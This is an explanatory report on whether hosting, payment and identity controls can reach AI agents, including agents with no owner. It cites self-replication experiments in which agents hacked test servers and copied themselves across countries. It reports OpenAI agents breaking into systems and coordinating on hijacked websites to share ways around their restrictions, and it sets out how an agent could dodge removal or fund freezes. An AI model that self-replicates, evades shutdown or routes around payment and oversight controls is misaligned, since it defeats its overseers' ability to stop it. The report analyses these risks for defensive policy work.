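The average removal rate across all hosts can be misleading, though. In another invented case, 60% of new copies start on strict hosts, which remove a fifth of the copies on their servers every day, and the other 40% start on lax hosts, which remove none. The population grows, even though removing a fifth of 60%, or 12%, of all copies each day would shrink it. Copies on the lax hosts survive and accumulate, so after a few weeks only about a quarter of all copies are on strict hosts, the overall removal rate is below 5% a day, and the population is doubling about every two weeks. This happens even if the agent never learns which hosts are lax, and the population would grow faster if it did.

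So a few lax hosts can offset the controls at many strict ones if the lax hosts have enough capacity and the agent can pay them. If the strict hosts refused every new copy, and those copies did not try again elsewhere, the population would still grow by 4% a day on the lax hosts. But the lax hosts would have to remove only slightly more than 4% of the copies a day to reverse that growth.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control by cloud providers and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread across companies and countries. They are right that such control can't stop somebody from building such an agent, but they understate what it could do, because if the agents keep becoming less prevalent, they eventually disappear.

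Real rates would also vary from day to day. A host that recognises one copy might use the same clue to find hundreds more, so removals could come in bursts. Copies can also fail without being removed by a host, as Spore.fun's thirteen descendants did, and these failures add to the rate of loss. A small population can die out by chance even if new copies usually start faster than existing ones disappear.

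The condition does not apply to an agent that its owner can switch off. If the insurer's agent has started 5,000 copies in the company's cloud account, the insurer can stop them all by closing the account or revoking the credentials they share. How quickly the copies multiplied affects the bill and the damage done before anyone noticed, but not whether the shutdown works. Speed affects whether the shutdown works only if copies reach machines or accounts outside the owner's control, and by then the insurer's agent is close to becoming an unowned one.

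### Have agents copied themselves?

The RepliBench tests of 2025, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, contained 86 tasks in 20 families. They covered four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights (its parameters) out of a developer's systems, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running. One of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, and no model had to complete the whole sequence.

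In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested the whole sequence in more than 1,000 experiments (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). In a typical run, a single prompt told an agent to break into a test server and install a working model and harness there, and the agent then worked without human help. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

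| Agent's model | Model it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |

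The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their scores, including Claude's 81%, therefore measure skill at breaking in and setting up a copy of another model, not copying themselves. The Qwen agents did copy themselves. For them, the higher figure in each row is more relevant, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

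The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with one prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies then spread to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test. The Decoder reports Palisade's view that shutting down such an agent would be a "jurisdictional nightmare". Once the copies were running, no single cloud provider could have removed them all, because each could suspend only its own machines.

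One complete chain shows that the process can work, but it does not show how often. If each step succeeded a third of the time, only about one chain in 27 would complete three steps without a retry. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. But a real agent could keep trying, because a failed attempt does not remove the copy that made it.

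The conditions were much easier than those on the internet. Each server had one deliberately simple weakness and none of the usual defences. It also held login details that a real web application would rarely expose, and the researchers gave the agent the target's address. Above all, every target had graphics processors powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said that malware has copied itself for decades, but knew of no real case of it carrying a language model.

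Speed would be less of a constraint. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. A population that doubled every hour would pass a million in 20 hours, so it would run out of suitable machines long before most victims detected the intrusion.

A cloud host might notice the copying sooner. Copying the larger Qwen model transfers about 119 gigabytes, and then the receiving machine's graphics processors become busy. But an engineering team installing a new model produces the same pattern, and the agents varied their methods from run to run. The pattern is probably most useful as a warning sign on accounts that have never run AI models.

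Palisade's agents were following instructions, so the study doesn't show that an agent would copy itself unasked. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although the success rate it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks. A criminal could release a self-copying agent and disappear, so a host would be dealing with an unowned agent from the start.

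### Decentralised computing and hacked machines

An agent might avoid the large cloud companies by using a decentralised computing market, where many people and businesses rent out their machines through shared software, often for cryptocurrency. There may be no single company that holds the customer's account or can inspect every machine. If the agent runs in a sealed environment, as Spore.fun's agents did, even the machine's owner can't see what it is doing.

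The owner of such a machine can still unplug it, but has less evidence to base that decision on and may not know what other machines the agent is using. Copies would therefore tend to accumulate in these markets, as with the lax hosts in the example. The markets' software may still have maintainers who can exclude a customer. Spore.fun's developers kept a kill switch, so decentralised hardware doesn't guarantee that an agent is beyond anyone's control. It is unclear how many copies these markets could support, or at what price. Few insurers would run a claims agent on strangers' computers, so stricter rules for these markets would mainly affect unowned agents.

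Hacked machines are a more serious gap, because the agent needs neither an account nor money to run on them. A network of hacked devices under remote control is called a botnet. In March 2026, the US Justice Department acted with Germany and Canada against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices. Most of the devices were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. A decade earlier, the malicious program Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak.

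A camera or router can't run a capable language model. It could relay an agent's traffic, take part in an attack or perhaps run a very small harness, but the agent's model would have to run elsewhere, so hacking a million cameras would not produce a million independent agents. To run its own model, an agent would need hacked servers with graphics processors, and many of those are in data centres whose operators can disconnect them.

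If an unowned agent is using a server that a hospital rents, the host can contact the hospital, which has good reason to want the agent removed. An identity check at sign-up would not have stopped the agent, because the hospital would have passed it. Monitoring and a quick way to reach the customer would help, just as much as they would if the hospital's own agent were at fault. But the host may have to leave the rest of the hospital's account running, and cleaning one server doesn't remove copies of the agent at other companies.

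### Could an AI botnet take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a much larger version of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He reasoned from the attack on Hugging Face that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's agents but more capable could do catastrophic harm.

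*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed within hours. Altman endorsed slower development and independent evaluators, but the quoted post did not mention a botnet.

Some evidence suggests that the swarm's behaviour was not a one-off. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had earlier turned a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki into a message board, where they left roughly 18,000 posts and shared ways around their restrictions. Researchers have since found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents used in this way. These cases are evidence that agents will coordinate without permission, but weaker evidence of persistence, because the agents were not trying to survive a determined effort to remove them.

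Several security specialists told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that they doubted the forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said such scenarios leave out the steps between the idea and reality. Amodei indeed gave few details of how the takeover would happen.

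Others thought a swarm could do great harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti expected meaningful disruption from thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed. These are also opinions from people in the security business, but their scenarios require far less to go right for the attacker than Amodei's does.

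Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said defenders have a clear means of control over AI swarms that they have never had over botnets. An ordinary botnet costs its operator little once the devices are infected, whereas an AI swarm constantly needs models and computing. If the swarm uses commercial models, their providers can cut it off, and if it uses open-weight models, its operator has to pay for computing.

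Palisade's experiment shows how an agent could avoid paying for some of its servers, because a swarm on hacked servers would leave the bill to its victims. The swarm would still need graphics processors, which are much scarcer than cameras and routers and easier for a data centre to disconnect. A takeover of the whole internet therefore looks unlikely within Amodei's period of March to September 2027. A smaller swarm that keeps moving between hacked and rented servers seems more plausible, and hosts could shrink it only by removing copies faster than it found new machines.

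## Do controls on payments reach both?

Unless an agent runs on hacked machines, somebody has to pay for its servers and inference. A company pays those bills for an enterprise agent, so the agent needs a payment system only for the purchases the company wants it to make. An unowned agent needs a payment system to receive money and to spend it.

Either kind of agent might pay with a card that somebody has authorised it to use, or from a cryptocurrency wallet. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, counts both as "digital wallets", but the two payment methods differ greatly in who can limit, reverse or freeze a payment.

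### A card payment delegated to an agent

Suppose the insurer lets its claims agent order a dehumidifier for the customer with the burst pipe. The agent uses AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent first drafts two *mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment, with conditions such as "a dehumidifier, up to £300, today only". An employee reads and approves them on a screen that no language model controls. The approved mandates include the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use them.

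The agent then picks a shop, which sends back a signed description of the basket and its price. The agent signs final mandates for that basket and sends the payment mandate to the *credential provider*, the company that supplies the card credential. The provider uses ordinary code, not a language model, to check the payment against the employee's conditions before releasing the credential. The shop similarly checks the basket, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this purchase. If the agent tries to buy a £3,000 television instead, both the credential provider and the shop should refuse.

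AP2 also lets a person approve each final basket. Many shoppers would probably choose this. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that consumers still hesitate to let agents spend their money.

The card networks also add checks. When it launched Agent Pay, Mastercard (2025) said that agents would have to register and be verified before they could pay. Banks and shops can then recognise a payment as coming from an agent. According to Eco, which has its own products in this market, the cardholder enrols the agent through a bank's app and the bank requests a token that stands in for the card number. Mastercard's network checks the token's time limit, spending limit and permitted shops before it authorises a payment. Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's equivalent, also gives agents tokens instead of card numbers. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor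 in agentic commerce*, reports that both networks have since released more tools for managing the risks of agents.

These checks can't stop an unwanted purchase that meets the approved conditions. If the employee approves "household goods up to £5,000" without reading it, the checks will allow the television. AP2 also forbids an agent to use one approval for several different purchases, but it relies on the agent to follow that rule, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider that wants to be sure an approval isn't reused has to keep its own record of used approvals.

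AP2 recommends that approvals expire as soon as the task allows, which would help with orphaned agents. If the analyst's invoice agent could also buy software, its purchases would stop when the analyst's approval ran out, and a colleague would have to decide whether to renew the approval. An agent whose owner had died would also stop buying things once its approval ran out. But a host usually charges monthly rent to a stored card, and those charges could continue after the agent's approvals expired.

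### A payment from a cryptocurrency wallet

x402 is a protocol for small automatic payments on the web. Its name comes from a long-neglected web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". Suppose the agent that sells hiking maps wants weather data from a site that charges one cent per request. The site answers the agent's request with code 402, a price and the address of its wallet. The agent signs a transfer with its own wallet's key and asks again. The site, or a company that handles payments for it, checks the signature, has the transfer recorded on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain) and sends the data.

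The agent doesn't need a bank account or a verified name to make the transfer, and nobody has to approve it unless whoever set up the wallet required approval.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains why such small payments might succeed now after failing for decades. People found it tiring to decide whether each web page was worth a few cents, but an agent can decide quickly within a policy its user sets. Businesses therefore have a reason to use x402 too.

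Allen and colleagues also find that x402 and similar protocols run overwhelmingly on *stablecoins*, tokens that hold a steady value, usually one US dollar. The main issuers are two companies, Circle (USDC) and Tether (USDT). Both can freeze tokens in someone's wallet and have done so in response to sanctions requests.

| | Delegated card payment | Stablecoin payment through x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can identify the payer? | The bank knows the cardholder, and the network knows the registered agent | Anyone can see the wallet's address, but perhaps only an exchange knows who is behind it |
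| Who can limit it? | The user, the bank and the network | Whoever set up the wallet, if they built in a limit |
| Who can refuse it? | The credential provider, the bank, the network and the shop | The seller or the company handling its payments |
| Who can reverse it? | The bank, through a chargeback | Nobody, though the seller can send a refund |
| Who can freeze the money? | The bank | The token's issuer, if it has kept that power |

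The type of payment matters more here than the protocol. AP2 can also settle in stablecoins through an extension that, according to Eco, Google developed with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and others. A stablecoin payment would still have the mandate's limits but would not have the card's chargeback.

### Freezing an agent's money

Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the network level. If the wallet holds USDC, however, Circle can block transfers of that USDC. The agent would still have its key and could sign transfers, but the token's software would reject them.

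An issuer can freeze funds without an owner's cooperation, so it could use a freeze against an unowned agent. Qu and colleagues propose freezing or seizing funds as a legal remedy because a court may have no person to order to pay. A single freeze cuts off all of an agent's copies if they share one wallet, but if each copy has its own, the issuer has to find the wallets one by one.

The issuer also needs to know which address to freeze and have a reason to freeze it. Investigators can help find the address by following money from one wallet to the next on the public ledger. But the ledger doesn't show whether a wallet belongs to an agent, or whether anyone is responsible for that agent. An issuer is therefore more likely to act after a victim or a court has identified a wallet than to discover a harmful agent itself.

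An agent that expected a freeze could convert its money into a cryptocurrency without an issuer, such as bitcoin or ether. Their prices fluctuate, so its reserve might no longer cover the rent. It could also keep most of its savings in bitcoin and buy a day's worth of stablecoins at a time. A freeze could then reach little of its money, but it would pay a fee on every conversion.

Identity checks mostly apply when people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, classed businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it. A person who converts an agent's earnings into dollars will therefore often have to pass an identity check at an exchange, but an agent that receives stablecoins and spends them directly on a server may never face one.

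In 2019 FinCEN extended the money-transmitter category to services that mix users' coins to hide where they came from. Allen and colleagues explain that this was the legal basis for prosecuting Roman Storm, a developer of the mixer Tornado Cash. The case depended on whether he was running a business rather than whether he had written the software. If an agent sets up and runs such a service by itself, it is unclear whom a prosecutor could charge. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the regulators who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not anticipate software making payments with no human involved.

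A company whose agent pays in stablecoins can usually stop it without a freeze, by taking back control of the wallet or leaving little money in it. In an example from Mastercard, a coffee shop asks an agent to build its website. The shop approves a budget, which it can fund with a card, a stablecoin wallet or credit. A *smart contract*, a program stored on a blockchain, records the authorisation. The agent then buys pictures, a domain name and hosting within that budget.

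*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) explains that nobody can alter a smart contract's code once it is in place, not even its creator. This helps if the contract contains the coffee shop's spending limit, because the agent can't change the limit. But it also means that someone who puts a harmful program on a blockchain can't change the program later.

### Can an agent earn enough to keep paying?

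Payment controls could also stop an unowned agent by making it unprofitable. Qu and colleagues express the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C<sub>inference</sub> + C<sub>tools</sub> + C<sub>cloud</sub> + C<sub>transactions</sub> + C<sub>retries</sub>

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. Its costs over the same period are inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts.

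The best earnings figure they cite comes from a LinkedIn post whose author described an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, or 10 cents a post. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens of output a day, which would cost about $75 at June 2026 prices. At the low end, Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model that costs about $1 an hour, or $24 a day.

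The table combines these figures for illustration. It assumes the same agent could earn $200 a week on any of the models, and it counts only inference costs. The last two rows are invented variations. In one, the cheap model is half price, and in the other, the expensive model costs a tenth as much to run.

| Daily inference cost | Left over from $28.57 | Left over after losing 20% of revenue | Loss of revenue that would wipe out the profit |
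|---|---|---|---|
| $75 (heavy use of a frontier model) | −$46.43 | −$52.14 | Already unprofitable |
| $24 (cheap model) | $4.57 | −$1.14 | 16% |
| $12 (cheap model at half price) | $16.57 | $10.86 | 58% |
| $7.50 (frontier model after a tenfold saving) | $21.07 | $15.36 | 74% |

With the cheap model, the agent makes a profit of $4.57 a day. If payment controls cost it 20% of its revenue, it loses $1.14 a day and eventually runs out of money. That 20% could be lost to customers who won't pay in cryptocurrency, conversion fees or an occasional freeze. Qu and colleagues suggest adding such economic friction for fully automated businesses.

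The omitted costs could eliminate this small profit even without payment controls. If failed attempts added a fifth to the inference bill, the agent would spend another $4.80 a day and lose money. A small profit would also limit how fast the agent could copy itself. If each new copy needed $100 for a server and its first bills, an agent saving $4.57 a day would need about three weeks to afford one.

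But the bottom half of the table shows that friction quickly becomes less effective as costs fall. At half the price, an agent using the cheap model makes a profit even if it loses half its revenue. Qu and colleagues describe inference costs as falling rapidly, and agents can also cut their own costs. In the CRUX project, which Bollinger and colleagues describe, researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere asked an agent to publish an iPhone app. It did so for about $1,000, with one unnecessary human intervention. Partway through, without being asked, it reorganised its work to cut its running costs by a factor of ten.

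The evidence on earnings is weaker than the evidence on costs. A LinkedIn post about one good week doesn't show how much an agent earns in a typical week, and search engines or advertisers might soon have stopped paying for 2,000 automated posts. Kudzu and many of the iLands agents reported no income. In the results that Qu and colleagues cite from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs, the best agents completed only 2.5% of the jobs to a professional standard. An agent with that success rate would attempt 40 jobs for each one it was paid for. If each attempt cost $5, it would spend $200 per paid job.

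That result dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the success rate is probably higher today. But a higher score would not settle whether agents can earn enough to cover their costs. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and costs together. They also argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time if it has savings.

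This arithmetic doesn't apply to an enterprise agent, because the insurer's claims agent doesn't have to cover its own costs. If payment friction made its purchases 20% more expensive, the insurer would complain to its bank and the agent would keep working.

### A wallet does not make an agent independent

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues list this among the field's misconceptions in their June 2026 survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group.

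In their terms, an agent has *intelligence autonomy* if it can act on its own perception and learning, and *execution autonomy* if others can't easily tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither. It automates payment, so the agent can pay without waiting for a person, as a bank's software can. Whoever runs the agent's server or model can still switch the agent off, however much money it has.

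IC3 receives money from industry, and one of the survey's two editors is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company. These ties make this finding more credible, because the industry would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

In their survey, Allen and colleagues nevertheless take the danger seriously. They use the term *unstoppable autonomous agents* for agents that nobody can shut down, whether somebody released them on purpose or they escaped and copied themselves. They leave open how anyone would detect and stop such an agent on decentralised computers. They also write that agents cannot yet copy themselves onto outside machines. That claim is too strong, because Palisade's agents had done so in May, although on deliberately weak servers.

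Researchers connected to IC3 have also looked at how independent existing agents are. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) started with more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects labelled as AI. They narrowed these to 1,035 that offered trading or investment on open blockchain networks and presented themselves as using AI, then chose ten for closer study.

Only three of the ten projects traded with pooled money, while two moved deposits between interest-paying schemes and five gave advice or simulated trades. This shows that even prominent "agents" often leave the trading to people. Yu and colleagues chose the ten for their size and variety, so we can't infer that 30% of all such projects trade.

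Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started the transactions. A blockchain records that a key signed a transfer, but not who or what used the key. An issuer or regulator trying to identify unowned agents from payment records alone would have the same difficulty.

Yu and colleagues also interviewed the teams behind two popular systems for building these agents. One team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight, and the other said that most agents on its platform had only basic connections to outside services. Two teams are too few to represent the industry, but both had a commercial reason to make their agents sound more capable than this.

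The money in these projects came largely from people who bought their tokens. By the end of February 2026, the 925,323 token holders across 11 projects had lost a total of $191.7 million, while the projects' treasuries had gained $34.3 million on paper. Some treasuries, including Truth Terminal's, had lost money on their investments. An agent funded by token sales can be rich for a while without being able to earn a steady income, and it may struggle to find new buyers once most earlier ones have lost money.

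Other surveys suggest that the agents also still depend on ordinary computers. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a review that found that most of the computing behind AI tokens happens outside the blockchain, which mainly handles coordination and payment.

### When banks stopped serving spammers

Spam offers a real-world test of whether cutting off payments can stop an automated business. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined three months of spam containing nearly a billion links. They traced the sellers' domain names and web hosts, and made more than 100 test purchases of medicines, software and imitation luxury goods to identify the banks that took the money.

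Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Payment was the hardest part of the business to replace. Sellers could replace a blocked domain name within minutes and had plenty of web hosts to choose from, but setting up payments with a new bank might take days or weeks because they had to satisfy the bank and follow the card network's rules.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed brand owners' efforts to act on this weakness, and the results, over two years. A brand owner bought a counterfeit product, identified the seller's bank from the card transaction and complained to the card network. The network then pressed the bank, which often closed the seller's account.

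The sellers responded by moving to other banks and by screening out customers who might be investigators, though the screening also lost them genuine sales. An occasional complaint only made a seller switch banks. Complaints did the most damage when brand owners kept making them, particularly against sellers of counterfeit software, some of whom went out of business.

An unowned agent that sells to the public would be in a similar position to those spammers. Most people who buy hiking maps want to pay by card, so the agent needs a bank or payment company to accept card payments for it. That company can close the agent's account without knowing where its servers are. The LinkedIn author's blogging agent was similarly vulnerable, because it earned its money through a platform that could have stopped paying.

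The precedent is weaker for an agent whose customers already hold cryptocurrency. In 2011 a spammer who could no longer take card payments lost most customers, but an agent that sells data to other agents could take stablecoins from the start. Stablecoin issuers are as concentrated as the spammers' banks were, so they might also be able to cut off payments. But Circle and Tether don't approve each new wallet the way the spammers' bank had to approve each new seller, so they can act only after somebody has identified the agent's wallet.

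The campaign also worked because spammers wanted a profit. It would have done little against someone who sent spam for political reasons and paid for it out of savings. Similarly, an agent with a large reserve or a subsidy could keep running long after its income stopped.

### Harm that involves no payment

A payment limit on an enterprise agent is most useful when the harmful action is a purchase. If the claims agent's mandate covers only dehumidifiers, it can't buy a television, whether it misunderstood its task, followed an attacker's hidden instructions or made a random mistake.

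Limits can also reduce losses from payments that the agent makes as part of its job. The insurer's bank could hold any payout above £5,000 until an employee confirms it. That would catch a false claim for £9,000 but let through ten false claims for £900 each, unless the bank also limited the daily total. A daily limit set too low would delay payments to customers with real burst pipes.

Many of the worst failures so far, including Kiro's deletion at Amazon and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, involved no purchase that a bank could have refused. A payment system can't detect a deleted database or a stolen file unless someone later tries to make money from the deletion or theft.

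A company's own bills may still give some warning. If the claims agent started using ten times its normal amount of inference, the insurer would eventually see the cost. But Bollinger and colleagues caution that spending by agents is hard to distinguish from spending by other automated activity.

An unowned agent on hacked servers could likewise delete files or spread false information without sending or receiving money. Payment controls would reach it only if it later needed to buy something or collect a ransom.

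As with access keys for models, the most useful payment control for both kinds of agent is probably making stolen credentials hard to use. If a card token works only with the claims agent's key, at approved shops and up to £300, it limits both a thief and a faulty claims agent.

Such restrictions don't help with an unowned agent's own money. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps for wallets and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when it spends unusually fast, but somebody has to install them. An agent with sole control of its key could move the money to a wallet that has neither. The companies that sell it servers and inference could still refuse anonymous stablecoins. The agent would then have to find other suppliers or a person willing to pay on its behalf. This refusal wouldn't affect an insurer that pays its suppliers by invoice.

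## Do agent identity systems reach both?

A seller that wants to accept only identified agents needs a way to identify them. Companies and standards bodies are building several systems for this, mostly for agents that already have an owner.

### Four things a website might want to know

Suppose the insurer's claims agent visits a hardware shop's website to order a dehumidifier. The shop might want to know which software is calling, which company runs it, which person authorised it and what it is allowed to do, and it would need separate evidence for each.

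| Question | Typical evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is calling? | A signature made with the agent's key | Who runs the software |
| Which company runs it? | A checked link between that key and a registered company | Whether anyone at the company wanted this order |
| Which person authorised it? | A credential issued after that person logged in | Whether the person understood the request |
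| What may it do? | Permissions and limits in the credential | Whether a permitted action is harmless |

Knowing an agent's software and permissions may be enough to block it, but a victim can't pursue anyone without knowing which company or person is responsible. An unowned agent can have a key and publish a list of its permissions, but it can't truthfully name a company or person that answers for it.

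### A signed request under Web Bot Auth

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by a name that the visitor's software sends with each request, or by its internet address. Anyone can copy the name, and cloud hosts rent the same address to different customers over time. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, and Major works at Google.

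The insurer creates a pair of keys. The agent keeps the private key, and the insurer publishes the public key at a web address, normally on its own domain. When the agent requests a page from the shop, it signs the shop's domain name together with a start time and an expiry time. The request includes the signature, a description of what the signature covers and the address of the public key. The shop fetches the key, checks the signature and saves the key for later visits. It can then allow, limit or block everything signed with keys from that address.

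A successful check shows that somebody with a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. If the key is in the standard location on the insurer's domain, the shop has fair evidence that the insurer is involved, because the domain's operator controls that location. But the protocol also accepts keys from other pages, including pages on shared hosting, where the address shows only that someone was able to put a file there.

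A basic signature covers the shop's name but not the page or the contents of an order, so anyone who obtains a copy of the request can reuse its signature at the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and an agent can choose to sign more of the request. If a thief steals the private key, the insurer can take down the public key, but shops that have saved a copy will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

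The bigger gap for unowned agents is that they can abandon one address and start again at another. The agent that sells hiking maps could buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

### A delegation credential

A delegation credential also identifies the person the agent is acting for and what that person has permitted it to do. The most common way to issue one is OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites use to let people log in with an account from another company.

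Suppose an employee wants the claims agent to fetch a repair quote from a builder's system. The employee logs in to the insurer's authorisation server and approves the task. The server issues a token, a signed piece of data that identifies the employee, the agent, the builder's system and the permitted action. The token expires after ten minutes. The agent sends the token with its request. The builder's system checks the server's signature and refuses anything the token doesn't permit, such as changing the quote.

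*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several additions to this basic design. Rich Authorization Requests let a token cover one claim instead of the whole claims database. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the agent to also sign with its own key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would keep permissions limited when the agent passes part of the job to another agent.

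The builder still has to trust that the insurer's server checked who the employee was. The token also can't show that the employee read the request carefully or that the agent is still working on the same task. If hidden text in the quote causes the agent to request every other customer's quote too, the token will block the extra requests only if it is narrow. AP2's payment approvals have the same weakness.

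The agent that sells hiking maps could run its own authorisation server and issue itself a token for anything, but the builder would have no reason to trust that server. The token is useful only if the builder already trusts its issuer.

### Infrastructure outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, first published in January 2025) treats identity as one part of a larger proposal. Most safety research tries to change the agents themselves. The paper argues that agents also need shared systems outside them that affect how they deal with people and services, much as drivers need traffic lights and speed cameras as well as training.

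The proposed infrastructure has three functions. *Attribution* connects an agent's actions with information about the agent. It includes "identity binding", or verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent, as a registry links a car's number plate to a person. It also includes certificates about an agent's properties and an ID for each running copy of the agent. If an agent splits a harmful job among several helpers, the IDs could link the helpers to the agent that created them.

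*Interaction* covers how agents deal with others. For example, a website could have a separate channel for agents and close it during an attack while people continue to use the site. *Response* covers what happens after something goes wrong, including incident reports and "rollbacks", which undo an agent's actions.

Identity binding can't work if there is nobody to bind the agent to, but some of the other measures don't need an owner. A bank can reverse a fraudulent card payment, and a website can close its agent channel, without finding out who is responsible. For unowned agents, those parts of the proposal may therefore be more useful than attribution.

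Separate channels for agents, rollbacks and incident reports also have limits. An agent can avoid a separate channel by using the website as a person would. Some harm can't be undone, and Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks might make developers and users less careful. No outside service monitors an agent that runs on local hardware, so Chan and colleagues suggest collecting reports from whoever deals with it. But if the agent is anonymous, those reports may not contain enough information for an investigator to use.

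Certificates can even make matters worse. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. The least trustworthy sites had a strong reason to want a certificate, and an agent that planned to defraud its customers would have the same reason.

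### Standards and deployment in 2026

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026). That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

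NIST's main project on agent identity is meant for organisations that deploy agents, so it doesn't directly address agents that have no organisation. The project was still at an early stage in mid-November, when NIST's cybersecurity centre was inviting comments on its scope (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST had already finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026), and added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) to its series on agent identity in October.

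NIST says customers' agents are harder for a company to deal with than its own. A business has little control over the agents its customers use, and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking for ways to give agents credentials linked to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

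The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has several drafts in progress. Its Web Bot Auth working group updated Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September. IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), an April draft, outlines a way to trace every agent to a responsible human but does not define a protocol for it. Forkast's *What is agent identity* reports that nobody had ratified a single agent identity standard by mid-2026. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities.

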